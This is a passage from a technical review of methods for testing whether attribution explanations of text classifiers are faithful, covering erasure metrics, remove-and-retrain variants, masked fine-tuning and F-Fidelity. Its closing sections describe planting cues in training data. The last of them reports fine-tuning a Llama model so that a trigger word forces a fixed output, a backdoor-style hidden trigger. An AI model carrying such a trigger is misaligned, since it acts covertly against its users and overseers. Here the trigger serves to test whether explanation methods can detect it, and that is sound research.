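The correction matters most when a classifier has a default label. Carton and colleagues' classifier for personal attacks in Wikipedia comments predicted "no attack" when given an empty text. Annotators mark few or no words in harmless comments, and these nearly empty rationales looked almost perfectly sufficient. After normalisation, they proved barely more informative than an empty text. On FEVER, erasing the rationale had seemed to affect the "refutes" label more than "supports". Normalisation largely removed this difference, so the gap came from the model's bias towards one label. Similar gaps on film reviews and MultiRC remained.

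However, the null difference does not help with the four small models. Their outputs all fall from 1 to 0 when every feature is missing, so D is 1 and the scores stay at 0.75 and 0.90. D corrects only for how far the output can fall, while NAOPC also accounts for how soon it can fall.

Carton and colleagues also found reasons to distrust comparisons between models. They tested the same human rationales on different classifiers. On five of six datasets, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest, although RoBERTa was the most accurate. Even the normalised scores kept fluctuating from one round of training to the next after accuracy had settled, so a comparison between two models might depend on when their training stopped.

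### What normalisation cannot correct

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, advise against comparing models by masking at all. They masked tokens in order of integrated gradients score until the predicted label changed, and calculated fidelity as 100 minus the average percentage of tokens masked. On Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not, BERT and RoBERTa had almost the same F1 (90.3 and 90.7), but their fidelity was 30.4 and 11.8.

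Much of the gap comes from texts on which the model's label never changed, however many tokens were masked. These made up 86% of the comments for RoBERTa and 9% for BERT. About 91% of the comments in the dataset were harmless, and masking words in a harmless comment gives no reason to call it toxic. RoBERTa's low score may therefore reflect reasonable robustness to missing words, and it is weak evidence of whether integrated gradients explained the model well.

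Probabilities can also change erratically as more words are masked. For the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words", masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the probability of a positive label from 99.1% to 71.7%. Masking "The" and "and" as well, which left only "words", raised it to 94.8%. Crothers and colleagues compared the models' internal representations of masked and intact texts, and found that masking makes texts less like anything in the training data, by an amount that differs between models.

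NAOPC adjusts for the size of a model's response to such inputs but still treats that response as a measure of how important the masked words are. If some order of masking disrupts a model, the beam search will find it and use it to set the upper limit, and an explanation that ranks the words correctly will then get a low score. GPT-2 may be easily disrupted in this way. It has no mask symbol, so Edin and colleagues replaced tokens with the end-of-text marker. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency then had similar values, so it made little difference whether the most or the least important tokens were replaced first. Edin and colleagues suspect that an end marker in mid-sentence disrupts the model whichever token it replaces.

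Even without odd inputs, the highest-scoring order need not be the most faithful one. In the AND model, x₁ and x₂ together contribute 0.7, and x₃ and x₄ contribute 0.3. Occlusion and Shapley values both rank x₁ and x₂ above x₃ and x₄, which seems right. Erasing the features in that order gives cumulative falls of 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.85, or 0.73 after normalisation. The order x₁, x₃, x₂, x₄ scores highest, because once x₁ is gone, erasing x₂ does not lower the output further. But it ranks x₃ above x₂, although x₂ has more influence on the output when the input is intact.

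For the AND model, the ranking from Shapley values gets the best possible sufficiency, but the ranking with the best comprehensiveness does not, so no single ranking reaches both limits. For the OR model, the Shapley ranking has perfect comprehensiveness but a normalised sufficiency of 0.27, where 0 is best. Normalisation makes the two linear models comparable, but the OR and AND models still get different scores for equally good explanations.

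Shanklin and colleagues argue that each measure tests its own claim about the model. If they are right, a normalised comprehensiveness of 1 means only that the search found no order of erasure more damaging than the ranking.

### Comparisons since then

Researchers still compare models by their erasure scores. *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure* (2025) compares the AOPC scores of models with and without synthetic chains of reasoning, and concludes that the chains improve comprehensiveness for some combinations of model and explanation method.

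*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) describes training RoBERTa to match token scores from several attribution methods. On customer queries to a bank, comprehensiveness rose from 56.7 to 68.2 and sufficiency improved from 35.9 to 24.0, which the paper presents as better interpretability. The paper divides each fall in probability by the probability for the full text, which corrects for differences in confidence but not for each model's limits. This training could make a model rely on fewer words. Both scores would then improve, as they do for the concentrated model, even if the attributions were no more accurate. As a separate benefit, accuracy on deliberately misleading queries rose from 70.3% to 85.0%.

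El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) compare raw scores from different models in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*. They trained copies of LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case concerns. Some copies had an additional training objective meant to reduce stereotyping. When the top 5% of tokens were kept and the rest masked, average sufficiency was worse with the objective (0.170) than without it (0.128), and it was worse for each of five training seeds. They conclude that the objective made explanations less faithful.

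The consistency across seeds is good evidence that the models differ, but the other results suggest that the difference may be in how they respond to masking. Keeping more of the important tokens should bring the output closer to the original, but for the ordinary models, sufficiency was 0.129 with 1% of the tokens kept and still 0.128 with 10%. For the models with the additional objective, it got worse, from 0.160 to 0.180. An objective built from randomly paired words had much the same effect as the one about stereotypes. El Kacemi and colleagues acknowledge that heavily masked texts may produce unreliable probabilities. Scoring a fully masked text and randomly chosen tokens for each model would help show how much of the change is related to the explanations.

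## When erased text no longer looks like text: retraining, fine-tuning and F-Fidelity

An erasure test runs a classifier on texts with some words erased, but the classifier learned from intact texts. If the predicted probability falls, the erased words may have mattered, or the classifier may be responding erratically to out-of-distribution input, meaning input unlike its training data.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be for images. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. A classifier that was right on 76.68% of the intact photographs was right on only 0.5% of the damaged ones, but new classifiers trained on damaged photographs reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels held enough information to classify most photographs, so the original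 classifier failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

### Confident answers to nonsense

Strange inputs can also make a model too confident. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the word with the lowest importance score as long as the model's answer stayed the same. Given a passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla, one model answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When only "did" was left of the question, it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. As a rationale, "did" would have a sufficiency of −0.13, a better score than the 0 that the full question would get.

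The procedure shortened questions about passages to an average of 2.3 words and the second sentence in SNLI's pairs to 1.5. People could no longer do the tasks. Their F1 on the passage questions fell from 80.6 to 31.7, and they showed little preference for the reduced questions over ones with randomly deleted words.

Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be unsure about nonsense. In another example, the passage said where each of two football teams had practised, and the question asked where the Broncos had. "Broncos" was the first word removed, which made the question unanswerable, yet the model's confidence was still about 0.9 when only "Where did practice Super" remained. The low score for "Broncos" was accurate, because the model made little use of the word. It is harder to say what the high confidence on "did" alone reveals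 about how the model processed the full question.

### Scores that depend on chance

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, by Hase, Xie and Bansal, gives a different account of the problem. They argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, but its response to unfamiliar input depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings. In their view, there is no doubt that replacing the words caused a given trained classifier's probability to fall, and a classifier that had known such inputs would be a different classifier.

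They imagine a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Erasing the word leaves only a mask symbol, which never occurred in training. Two copies of this classifier both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one happens to give the mask symbol 0.9 and the other 0.1. The comprehensiveness of "superb" is then 0.05 for the first copy and 0.85 for the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

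The damage depends partly on how the tester removes words. Hase and colleagues removed random tokens from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa models in five ways, and took accuracy as a sign of how closely the altered texts resembled the models' training data. Replacing tokens with mask symbols and blocking the model's attention to them both worked well. Accuracy was up to 10.5 points lower when they set embeddings to zero, and up to 4.7 points lower when they deleted the tokens. Averaging over replacement words suggested by a language model often lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, perhaps because the new words introduced misleading evidence. ERASER scores from different software may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the explanations.

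### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). An attribution method scores every pixel of every image in the training and test sets. The tester replaces the highest-scoring 10% with the average colour, trains new classifiers from scratch on the damaged training images, and measures their accuracy on the damaged test images. The tester repeats this for larger shares, up to 90%. If the method found the important pixels, accuracy should fall faster than when the tester replaces random pixels.

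Plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third method did no better than random removal on three image datasets. Two methods that combine the gradients of many noisy copies of an image did much better. The experiments required 540 modified datasets, with five classifiers trained on each.

Retraining makes the model familiar with the damaged inputs, but it also changes what the test measures. Hooker and colleagues illustrate ROAR with artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features contain information about the label, while all 16 share random noise. They rank the 12 uninformative features first, which they call the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy falls quickly as these features are removed, so the ranking looks good. If the model is retrained, its accuracy holds until all 12 are gone, and the ranking looks bad, as they think it should.

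However, the least-squares formula gives the 12 features nonzero weights, because the model uses them to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model used these features, though a retrained model can do without them. ROAR therefore measures how much of the information about the label an explanation locates in the data. Faithfulness concerns what one particular model used, and here the fall without retraining is informative about that.

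### The leak through the mask

A retrained classifier can also learn from which parts of the input were erased. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of classifying images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution method marks the object, so the tester blanks out the left side of one class and the right side of the other. The new classifier can then tell the classes apart by which side is blank. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the good explanation a bad score.

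They express this as an identity. Let C be the label, M the mask that records which pixels are gone, and x′ the damaged image. With I for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another,

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third offsets the second to the extent that the damaged image hides the mask. If the removed pixels have a special colour, the image reveals the mask, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second. In the left-or-right example with equally common classes, the remaining pixels may contain no information about the label while the mask contains one bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy.

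Rong and colleagues fill the holes with noisy averages of the neighbouring pixels, so that the mask is hard to see. They call this test ROAD, for "remove and debias". They found that retraining made little difference to the results once the leak was reduced, and skipping it saves up to 99% of the computation. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD still have another bias, related to how blurry an attribution is.

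This remedy has no obvious equivalent for text, because averaging two neighbouring words does not produce a word. A mask symbol shows exactly where a word was, so a retrained classifier can exploit the mask just as a predictor can learn a selector's code.

### A recursive version for text

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted ROAR to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* and tried to solve a different problem, redundancy. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a classifier might rely only on "great". A faithful explanation would then highlight "great" and ignore "liked". But once "great" is masked, a retrained classifier can learn to use "liked", so its accuracy barely falls and the explanation wrongly appears unfaithful.

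Their version, Recursive ROAR, masks the top 10% of tokens, trains a new model on the masked texts, computes new importance scores from that model, and masks another 10%. A faithful method should highlight "liked" as soon as the new model begins to use it. On Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, with a linear model's weights as the explanation, Recursive ROAR matched the ideal order of removal, but ordinary ROAR did not.

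To summarise the results in one number, let p(r) be the model's performance after masking a share r of the tokens in order of importance, and b(r) its performance after masking the same share at random. The score is

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - p(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - b(1)\big)\,dr}.$$

A score of 1, or 100%, means performance drops at once to the level reached when every token is masked. Zero means the method does no better than random masking. The table gives some of the scores in percent. The recurrent network has an attention component, like those Jain and Wallace studied. bAbI-3 consists of artificial questions that require three sentences from a passage to answer.

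| Dataset and model | Attention | Gradient | Input-times-gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, recurrent network | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | – | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI, recurrent network | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| SNLI, RoBERTa | – | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-3, recurrent network | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |
| bAbI-3, RoBERTa | – | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

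No method is best for every model and dataset. On SNLI, integrated gradients did better than the other methods for RoBERTa but worse than random masking for the recurrent network. Madsen, Meade and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so developers have to measure it for their own combination. They add that integrated gradients takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient and is rarely worth it. Some estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the −27.9 in the last row runs from −77.0 to −9.9.

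The recursive version still leaks the label. Suppose "and" is a weak sign of a positive review, and the method gives it a high score only in positive reviews. Masking then removes "and" from the positive reviews but leaves it in the negative ones, where it becomes a perfect sign of a negative review. Performance should never rise as words are masked, but for RoBERTa on bAbI-3 it rose slightly when 60% of the words were masked. The leak occurs because the scores explain the correct label, which the tester knows but a user would not. Madsen, Meade and colleagues argue that the leak can only make a method look less faithful than it is. If so, the positive scores in the table are more trustworthy than the low ones.

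A more serious limitation is that the test covers a series of models rather than one. Once half the tokens are masked, the scores come from a model trained on half-masked texts, and none of them is part of the explanation that a user of the original model would see. Madsen, Meade and colleagues acknowledge that the result describes an architecture, not a particular trained model.

### Training the classifier to expect masks

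Testers can avoid these substitute models if the classifier itself has learned to handle masked text. Hase and colleagues proposed this in 2021 and called it Counterfactual Training. For every training text, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Accuracy on intact texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. Accuracy on texts with randomly removed tokens rose by up to 22.9 points, and the way the tokens were removed no longer mattered much.

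The erasure scores changed considerably. The table gives comprehensiveness in percentage points for BERT models with ordinary training and with Counterfactual Training.

| Dataset | LIME: ordinary | LIME: counterfactual | Integrated gradients: ordinary | Integrated gradients: counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 | 75.3 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 36.3 | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 34.0 | 26.5 | 20.9 |
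| FEVER | 33.9 | 22.1 | 17.8 | 13.7 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 28.6 | 15.5 | 11.8 |

On every dataset except SNLI, both methods' comprehensiveness scores fell by between a fifth and a third. Hase and colleagues take this as evidence that unfamiliar input had inflated the scores, since it is easier to find words whose removal disrupts a model that has never seen such removals. That is probably part of the reason, but a model trained on fragments also learns to manage with fewer words, so it may rely less on each one. The experiment cannot separate the two effects. LIME still scored higher than integrated gradients on every dataset, so the unfamiliar input had distorted the size of the scores more than the ranking of these two methods.

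In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 datasets using both intact and masked texts. They left half the texts in each small training batch intact. For each of the others, they drew a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masked that share of tokens at random. They found no loss of performance on intact texts, although training took roughly twice as many passes through the data and sometimes failed on two artificial datasets.

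They then checked whether masked texts were still unusual inputs for the new models. When every token is masked, the best a classifier can do is pick the most common label. Ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than that, while the new ones matched it. They also used a statistical test to compare the network's internal activity on texts masked by an explanation with its activity on randomly masked validation texts. This matters because an explanation removes the most informative words together, which random masking rarely does. The test consistently found no difference for the new models, apart from a few datasets at 100% masking. Such a test can miss a difference, so the result supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

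The faithfulness test is Recursive ROAR without the retraining. On SST, plain gradients scored 40.4%, compared with 26.1% under Recursive ROAR, and unsigned integrated gradients scored 45.3%, compared with 32.9%. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar warn that this comparison is imperfect because the models differ and Recursive ROAR leaks the label. Occlusion scored 171.3% when it kept the sign of each word's effect. Signed occlusion can exceed 100% because it removes only the words that support the label and leaves the words against it, which can push the model towards the opposite label. Occlusion generally did better than gradients, as expected when the explanation and the test both mask words.

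In this approach, the tester examines the same model that the developer deploys. But the developer has to adopt the training method beforehand, so the approach cannot assess a classifier that somebody else has finished. Training also rewards the model for guessing from whatever words are left, such as "and", because a positive review keeps its label even when all its words of praise are masked. Feng and colleagues had tried the opposite remedy, fine-tuning their models to be as uncertain as possible about reduced inputs. Accuracy was almost unchanged, and the average length of the reduced questions about passages grew from 2.3 words to 5.0. Both remedies make erased text familiar to the model, but they teach it different responses, so erasure scores will depend on which response the developer chose.

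### How F-Fidelity works

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, combine fine-tuning with a limit on how much the tester may remove. Their method builds on a pair of simpler measures. For a text x_i with the correct label y_i, let m_i be the explanation, which consists of the s highest-scoring tokens. Plain fidelity is

$$\text{Fid}^+ = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i) = y_i\big) - \mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i \setminus m_i) = y_i\big)\Big],$$

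where 𝟙 is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Fid⁻ is the same except that it keeps only m_i. The two measures correspond to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but they count correct labels instead of measuring probabilities. A text that the model misclassifies can therefore never raise the score.

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) introduced a milder version, R-Fidelity. It removes a random fraction α⁺ of the explanation instead of all of it, and averages the result over many draws. For the second measure, it removes a random fraction α⁻ of the tokens outside the explanation. The damaged inputs are closer to the originals, but removing half of a long explanation may still remove a large part of the text.

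F-Fidelity adds two steps. The tester first makes a copy of the classifier, f^r, and fine-tunes it on inputs from which up to a share β of the elements has been removed at random. The masks do not depend on any explanation, so they cannot leak the label. The tester then limits the removals to the same share. For a text of T tokens,

$$\alpha^+ = \min\left(\alpha^+_{\text{orig}},\, \frac{\beta T}{s}\right), \qquad \alpha^- = \min\left(\alpha^-_{\text{orig}},\, \frac{\beta T}{T-s}\right),$$

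so the test never removes more than βT tokens. The first score is

$$\text{FFid}^+ = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\mathbb{1}\big(f^r(x_i) = y_i\big) - P\big(f^r(\chi^+(x_i)) = y_i\big)\Big],$$

where χ⁺ removes a random fraction α⁺ of the explanation and the software estimates the probability P from 50 draws. FFid⁻ uses χ⁻, which removes a random fraction α⁻ of the remaining tokens. By default, β is 0.1 and both original fractions are 0.5.

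In a review of 200 tokens, the test can remove at most 20. If the explanation has 20 tokens, the test removes a random 10 of them. If the explanation has 60, half would be 30, so the test removes only 20. For FFid⁻, half of the other 140 tokens would be 70, so the test again removes only 20.

The limit keeps the inputs familiar but makes the test less demanding. FFid⁻ no longer tests whether the explanation is enough to produce the label, since at least 90% of the text is always present. Redundancy also becomes harder to detect. In the earlier example of a 200-word review with 30 words of praise, any one of which is enough to produce the label, removing 20 words can never change the label, so FFid⁺ is 0 for every explanation, including a perfect one.

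One advantage of F-Fidelity over ROAR is speed, because a single fine-tuned copy of the model serves for every attribution method. Comparing two methods on a set of small photographs took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 with ROAR, and the gap grows with each method added.

### Finding the size of an explanation

An attribution ranks tokens but does not determine how many belong in the explanation. Zheng and colleagues prove that FFid⁺ can be used to find this number under idealised conditions. They assume that the elements of each input fall into tiers of importance with fixed sizes c₁, c₂ and so on, and that the probability of the correct label depends only on how many elements of each tier remain. They also assume that the ranking comes from exact Shapley values, and that the fine-tuned copy gives accurate probabilities whenever at most βT elements are missing. Then the expected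 FFid⁺ never falls as s grows from 0 to c₁, and never rises once s exceeds both c₁ and βT/α⁺ (with α⁺ at its original value).

Suppose the test uses its default settings, and 60 of the 200 tokens are equally important while the rest are irrelevant. At s = 20, the test removes 10 important tokens. At s = 40, it removes 20, which is the limit. It still removes 20 important tokens as s rises to 60, so the score stays level. At s = 120, half of the tokens it draws from are irrelevant, so only about 10 of the 20 it removes are important and the score is lower. The score starts to fall at s = 60, which is the true number of important tokens.

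In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, where the digit covered a known 10% to 25% of the picture, the curves had roughly this shape, but with smooth bends instead of sharp corners. Text fits the assumptions less well, because words differ in importance by degrees and often work in combination. The theorem also assumes that the ranking is correct, so a developer who doubts the ranking cannot use the curve to find out how long the explanation should be.

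### A test with known amounts of noise

To compare their measure with others, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations whose order of quality they already knew. They took an explanation from an established method and mixed in random noise, usually at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. A good measure should rank the six versions from least to most noisy. They computed each measure for explanations covering between 5% and 95% of the input and combined the results. The table gives the correlation between the amount of noise and the overall score for erasing important elements, where −1 is ideal. GradCAM and SmoothGrad-Squared are attribution methods for images.

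| Data and original explanation | Plain fidelity | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, GradCAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| CIFAR-100 images, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet images, GradCAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| SST2 text, recurrent network, integrated gradients | −1.00 | – | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| SST2 text, transformer, integrated gradients | −0.94 | – | −1.00 | −1.00 |

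In the first row, plain fidelity and ROAR rank the explanations almost backwards, giving the noisiest ones the best scores. One possible reason is that GradCAM marks a compact region, whereas noise scatters the erased pixels over the whole image, which may disrupt the classifier more. F-Fidelity gets the direction right, but its correlation was only −0.26 when the explanations came from LayerCAM, a similar method. The other measures did worse.

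On text, including BoolQ, plain fidelity was already close to perfect. The paper prints its correlation on BoolQ as 1.00, evidently a sign error, since the other entries imply −1.00. Zheng and colleagues conclude that text classifiers tolerate missing words well, and recommend simpler measures for many text tasks. They suggest deciding case by case, by masking random elements and checking how far accuracy falls. With 10% masked, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 41.8%, while that of the recurrent network on SST2 fell only from 82.5% to 79.8%.

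The transformer on SST2 was less robust, falling from 80.9% to 73.3%, but fine-tuning limited the fall to about two points. ERASER also removes up to half the tokens, five times as many as this check. The advice is based on recurrent networks with one hidden layer and transformers with two or four layers, so it may not hold for the larger pretrained models that most studies of explanations use. For BERT, Counterfactual Training changed comprehensiveness by up to a third.

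The noise test may also be too easy. A measure passes if it can detect a 20% difference in random noise, but Zaman and Belinkov found that the methods researchers want to compare are often much harder to tell apart. These methods also make systematic errors, such as missing a word that has a substitute, and a measure that detects noise well could still detect these errors poorly. On text, three measures had perfect or nearly perfect results, so the test gives little reason to choose between them.

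It also assumes that the original explanation is good. Under Recursive ROAR, integrated gradients did worse than random masking for a recurrent network on SNLI. If that result is right, adding noise to those explanations would improve them, and a measure that ranked the noisier ones lower would be wrong. The SST2 experiments are safer because integrated gradients scored well on that dataset under Recursive ROAR. A stricter test is to plant a cue in the training data, so that the right explanation is known in advance.

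### Scores from a fine-tuned copy

F-Fidelity computes both terms of its score with the fine-tuned copy, so the original classifier doesn't directly affect the result. Hase and colleagues had already objected to EVAL-X, the separately trained evaluator, because an evaluation model may not reflect whether an explanation is faithful to the model that does the task. The objection also applies to F-Fidelity, though less strongly, since its copy starts from the original's weights.

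Zheng and colleagues offer some evidence that the fine-tuned copy stays close to the original model. On intact CIFAR-100 images, one network's accuracy was 73.2% before fine-tuning and 73.1% after, and GradCAM highlighted similar regions in the examples they show, but a second network's accuracy fell from 50.3% to 46.9%. They also found that a larger β makes the copy more robust but reduces its agreement with the original's predictions, so they recommend a moderate value such as 0.1.

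Even if the fine-tuned copy gave the same labels as the original classifier, it might not rely on the same words. The BERT copies that McCoy and colleagues trained agreed on most ordinary items but not on unusual ones. Suppose the original classifier relies entirely on "superb", and fine-tuning on masked texts teaches the copy to use "brilliant" when "superb" is missing. An explanation that names only "superb" is faithful to the original, but it scores 0 because removing that word no longer changes the copy's label.

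A developer who controls the training can avoid this by deploying and explaining the fine-tuned copy instead of the original, which turns F-Fidelity into a milder form of masked fine-tuning. An outside auditor, who has to work with the classifier as it is, could run plain erasure on the original and F-Fidelity on the copy. If the two rank the explanations differently, either unfamiliar input has distorted the erasure result or fine-tuning has changed what the model relies on, and the auditor cannot tell which from the scores alone.

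## Experiments in which the right explanation is known

Testers can know in advance what a faithful explanation should show if they choose what the model will rely on. They plant a cue in the training texts, such as an invented word that occurs only in positive reviews, train a classifier on those texts, and confirm that it uses the cue. A faithful attribution should then give the cue the highest score. Human annotations can't supply the correct answer for such a test. As *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) makes explicit, the correct answer is whatever influences the model's prediction, even if the model ought not to use it.

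### Planting words in reviews

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted invented tokens in film-review sentences from SST, full IMDB reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not. They copied random texts, inserted the tokens at random positions in the copies, and set each copy's label by a rule. The copies made each dataset 20% larger.

The experiments used three rules. In the simplest, a single token determines the label, with #0 for one class and #1 for the other. In the "token in context" rule, #0 and #1 count only if a third token is also present. In the "ordered pair" rule, both tokens occur and their order determines the label. Real classifiers learn similar combinations. For example, when a review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT models trained on IMDB largely ignore the rest of the review, although "3" alone means little.

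To confirm that the models used the cue, Bastings and colleagues tested them on texts that all contained it. Models trained with the planted texts were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The other words in these texts therefore did not help predict the label. Learning the cue lowered average accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points.

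The table shows the share of planted tokens in IMDB reviews that each method ranked first (for the simplest rule) or in the top two (for the other rules).

| Method | Recurrent: single token | Recurrent: in context | Recurrent: ordered pair | BERT: single token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
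| Input-times-gradient | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The length of the gradient worked best for BERT but poorly for the recurrent network when the rule involved two tokens. A method scores 0.50 on such a rule if it finds one token and misses the other. On toxic comments with the token-in-context rule, a user would have had to read to the 26th-ranked token on average to find both. Success with single-token rules also did not reliably predict success with harder ones. In the recurrent network, input-times-gradient always found the token in single-token rules but found only 35% of the tokens in the token-in-context rule.

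Bastings and colleagues recommend the length of the gradient for finding simple word combinations that decide BERT's label. Others had considered this score unsuitable because it has no sign. It did worse than integrated gradients for RoBERTa on IMDB in Recursive ROAR, but that test depends on the ranking of many words, while the test by Bastings and colleagues depends only on finding one or two decisive tokens. Each result comes from a single training run. The planted tokens were new to the vocabulary, so the result may not carry over to cues made of ordinary words.

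### How settings changed the result

Averaging a token's derivatives instead of taking their length reduced the score for single tokens in BERT from 0.99 to 0.41, probably because positive and negative derivatives cancel. Bastings and colleagues think this choice explains why another study found single planted tokens in SST only 12–13% of the time.

Integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. For BERT and ordered pairs in SST, it found 71% of the tokens when the baseline was mask symbols, 31% when it was all-zero embeddings, and 14% when it was padding symbols. Sundararajan and colleagues use the all-zero baseline for text. With the mask baseline, explaining the probability instead of the logit reduced the score for single tokens in toxic comments from 0.69 to 0.28. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 mostly had little effect.

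LIME's score depended on the number of altered copies of the text it used. For ordered pairs in IMDB reviews, its score for BERT rose from 0.44 with 100 copies to 0.70 with 1,000, but only to 0.71 with 3,000. The score also depended on which symbol replaced the missing words. On SST with the token-in-context rule, LIME scored 0.88 for BERT with the unknown-word symbol and 0.62 with the mask symbol. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because the unknown-word symbol appeared during BERT's fine-tuning but the mask symbol did not.

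### Making the cue necessary

A model may not need a planted cue to predict the label. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a benchmark of images in which the relative importance of objects and backgrounds was supposedly known. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, argue that when the background alone determines the label, a model can ignore an object that also correlates with it. They also examined a benchmark of dog and bird images whose backgrounds matched the labels. A model trained on it could reach high accuracy from the animals alone or the backgrounds alone, so a correct explanation need not highlight the backgrounds.

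Their remedy is to weaken the original evidence by randomly changing labels before planting the cue. If each example in a two-label dataset keeps its label with probability r, a model that doesn't use the cue has an expected accuracy no higher than the larger of r and 1 − r. At r = 0.5, the original evidence doesn't help predict the label. A model that then gets 97% of 1,000 test texts right must be using the cue, because the probability of doing so by guessing is negligible.

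Zhou and colleagues applied this to 12,000 beer reviews. They assigned labels at random, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A recurrent network with attention learned the rule and was more than 97% accurate. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention (10.3% on average over 11 training runs), whereas a faithful attribution would have given them nearly all of it. The encoder may have passed information about the articles to neighbouring words, as Jain and Wallace suspected in their experiments, but someone reading the attention weights would still not have discovered the rule.

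In a second experiment, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. All the articles in the other half were the same randomly chosen word. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average, about as much as the uninformative ones.

Select-then-predict models did better. In the first experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained two of them, Lei and colleagues' design and a version of HardKuma, to select between 7% and 15% of the words. Both selected almost exactly the articles, except that HardKuma at the lowest rate tended to select the first few words of the review. In the second experiment, both models again selected almost only articles, but their selections included uninformative ones and left out some informative ones, especially in Lei and colleagues' design.

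This shows another limit of the exclusion guarantee, which doesn't ensure that the predictor uses every word in the extract. A reader who saw both kinds of article in an extract could not tell which kind decided the label. Zhou and colleagues found no sign of the codes that selectors can use to signal a label.

They also tested five attribution methods on bird photographs with added artefacts such as blur and watermarks. SHAP, the best method, placed an average of only 69% of its score in the altered region, which covered an average of 40% of the image. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, even though its absence was just as informative.

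Zhou and colleagues call their experiments "unit tests", after the small checks that programmers run on individual parts of a program. They recommend that developers try an explanation method on a model guaranteed to use a known feature before relying on the method for the real model.

### Cues planted in language models

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters, Llama-3.2-1B, to answer any prompt containing a trigger word with one fixed token and to answer other prompts normally. A second version responded to the trigger more reliably but was worse at other tasks. The table shows the average share of the attribution that fell on the trigger.

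| Method | First version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| SHAP variant of LIME | 0.013 | 0.135 |
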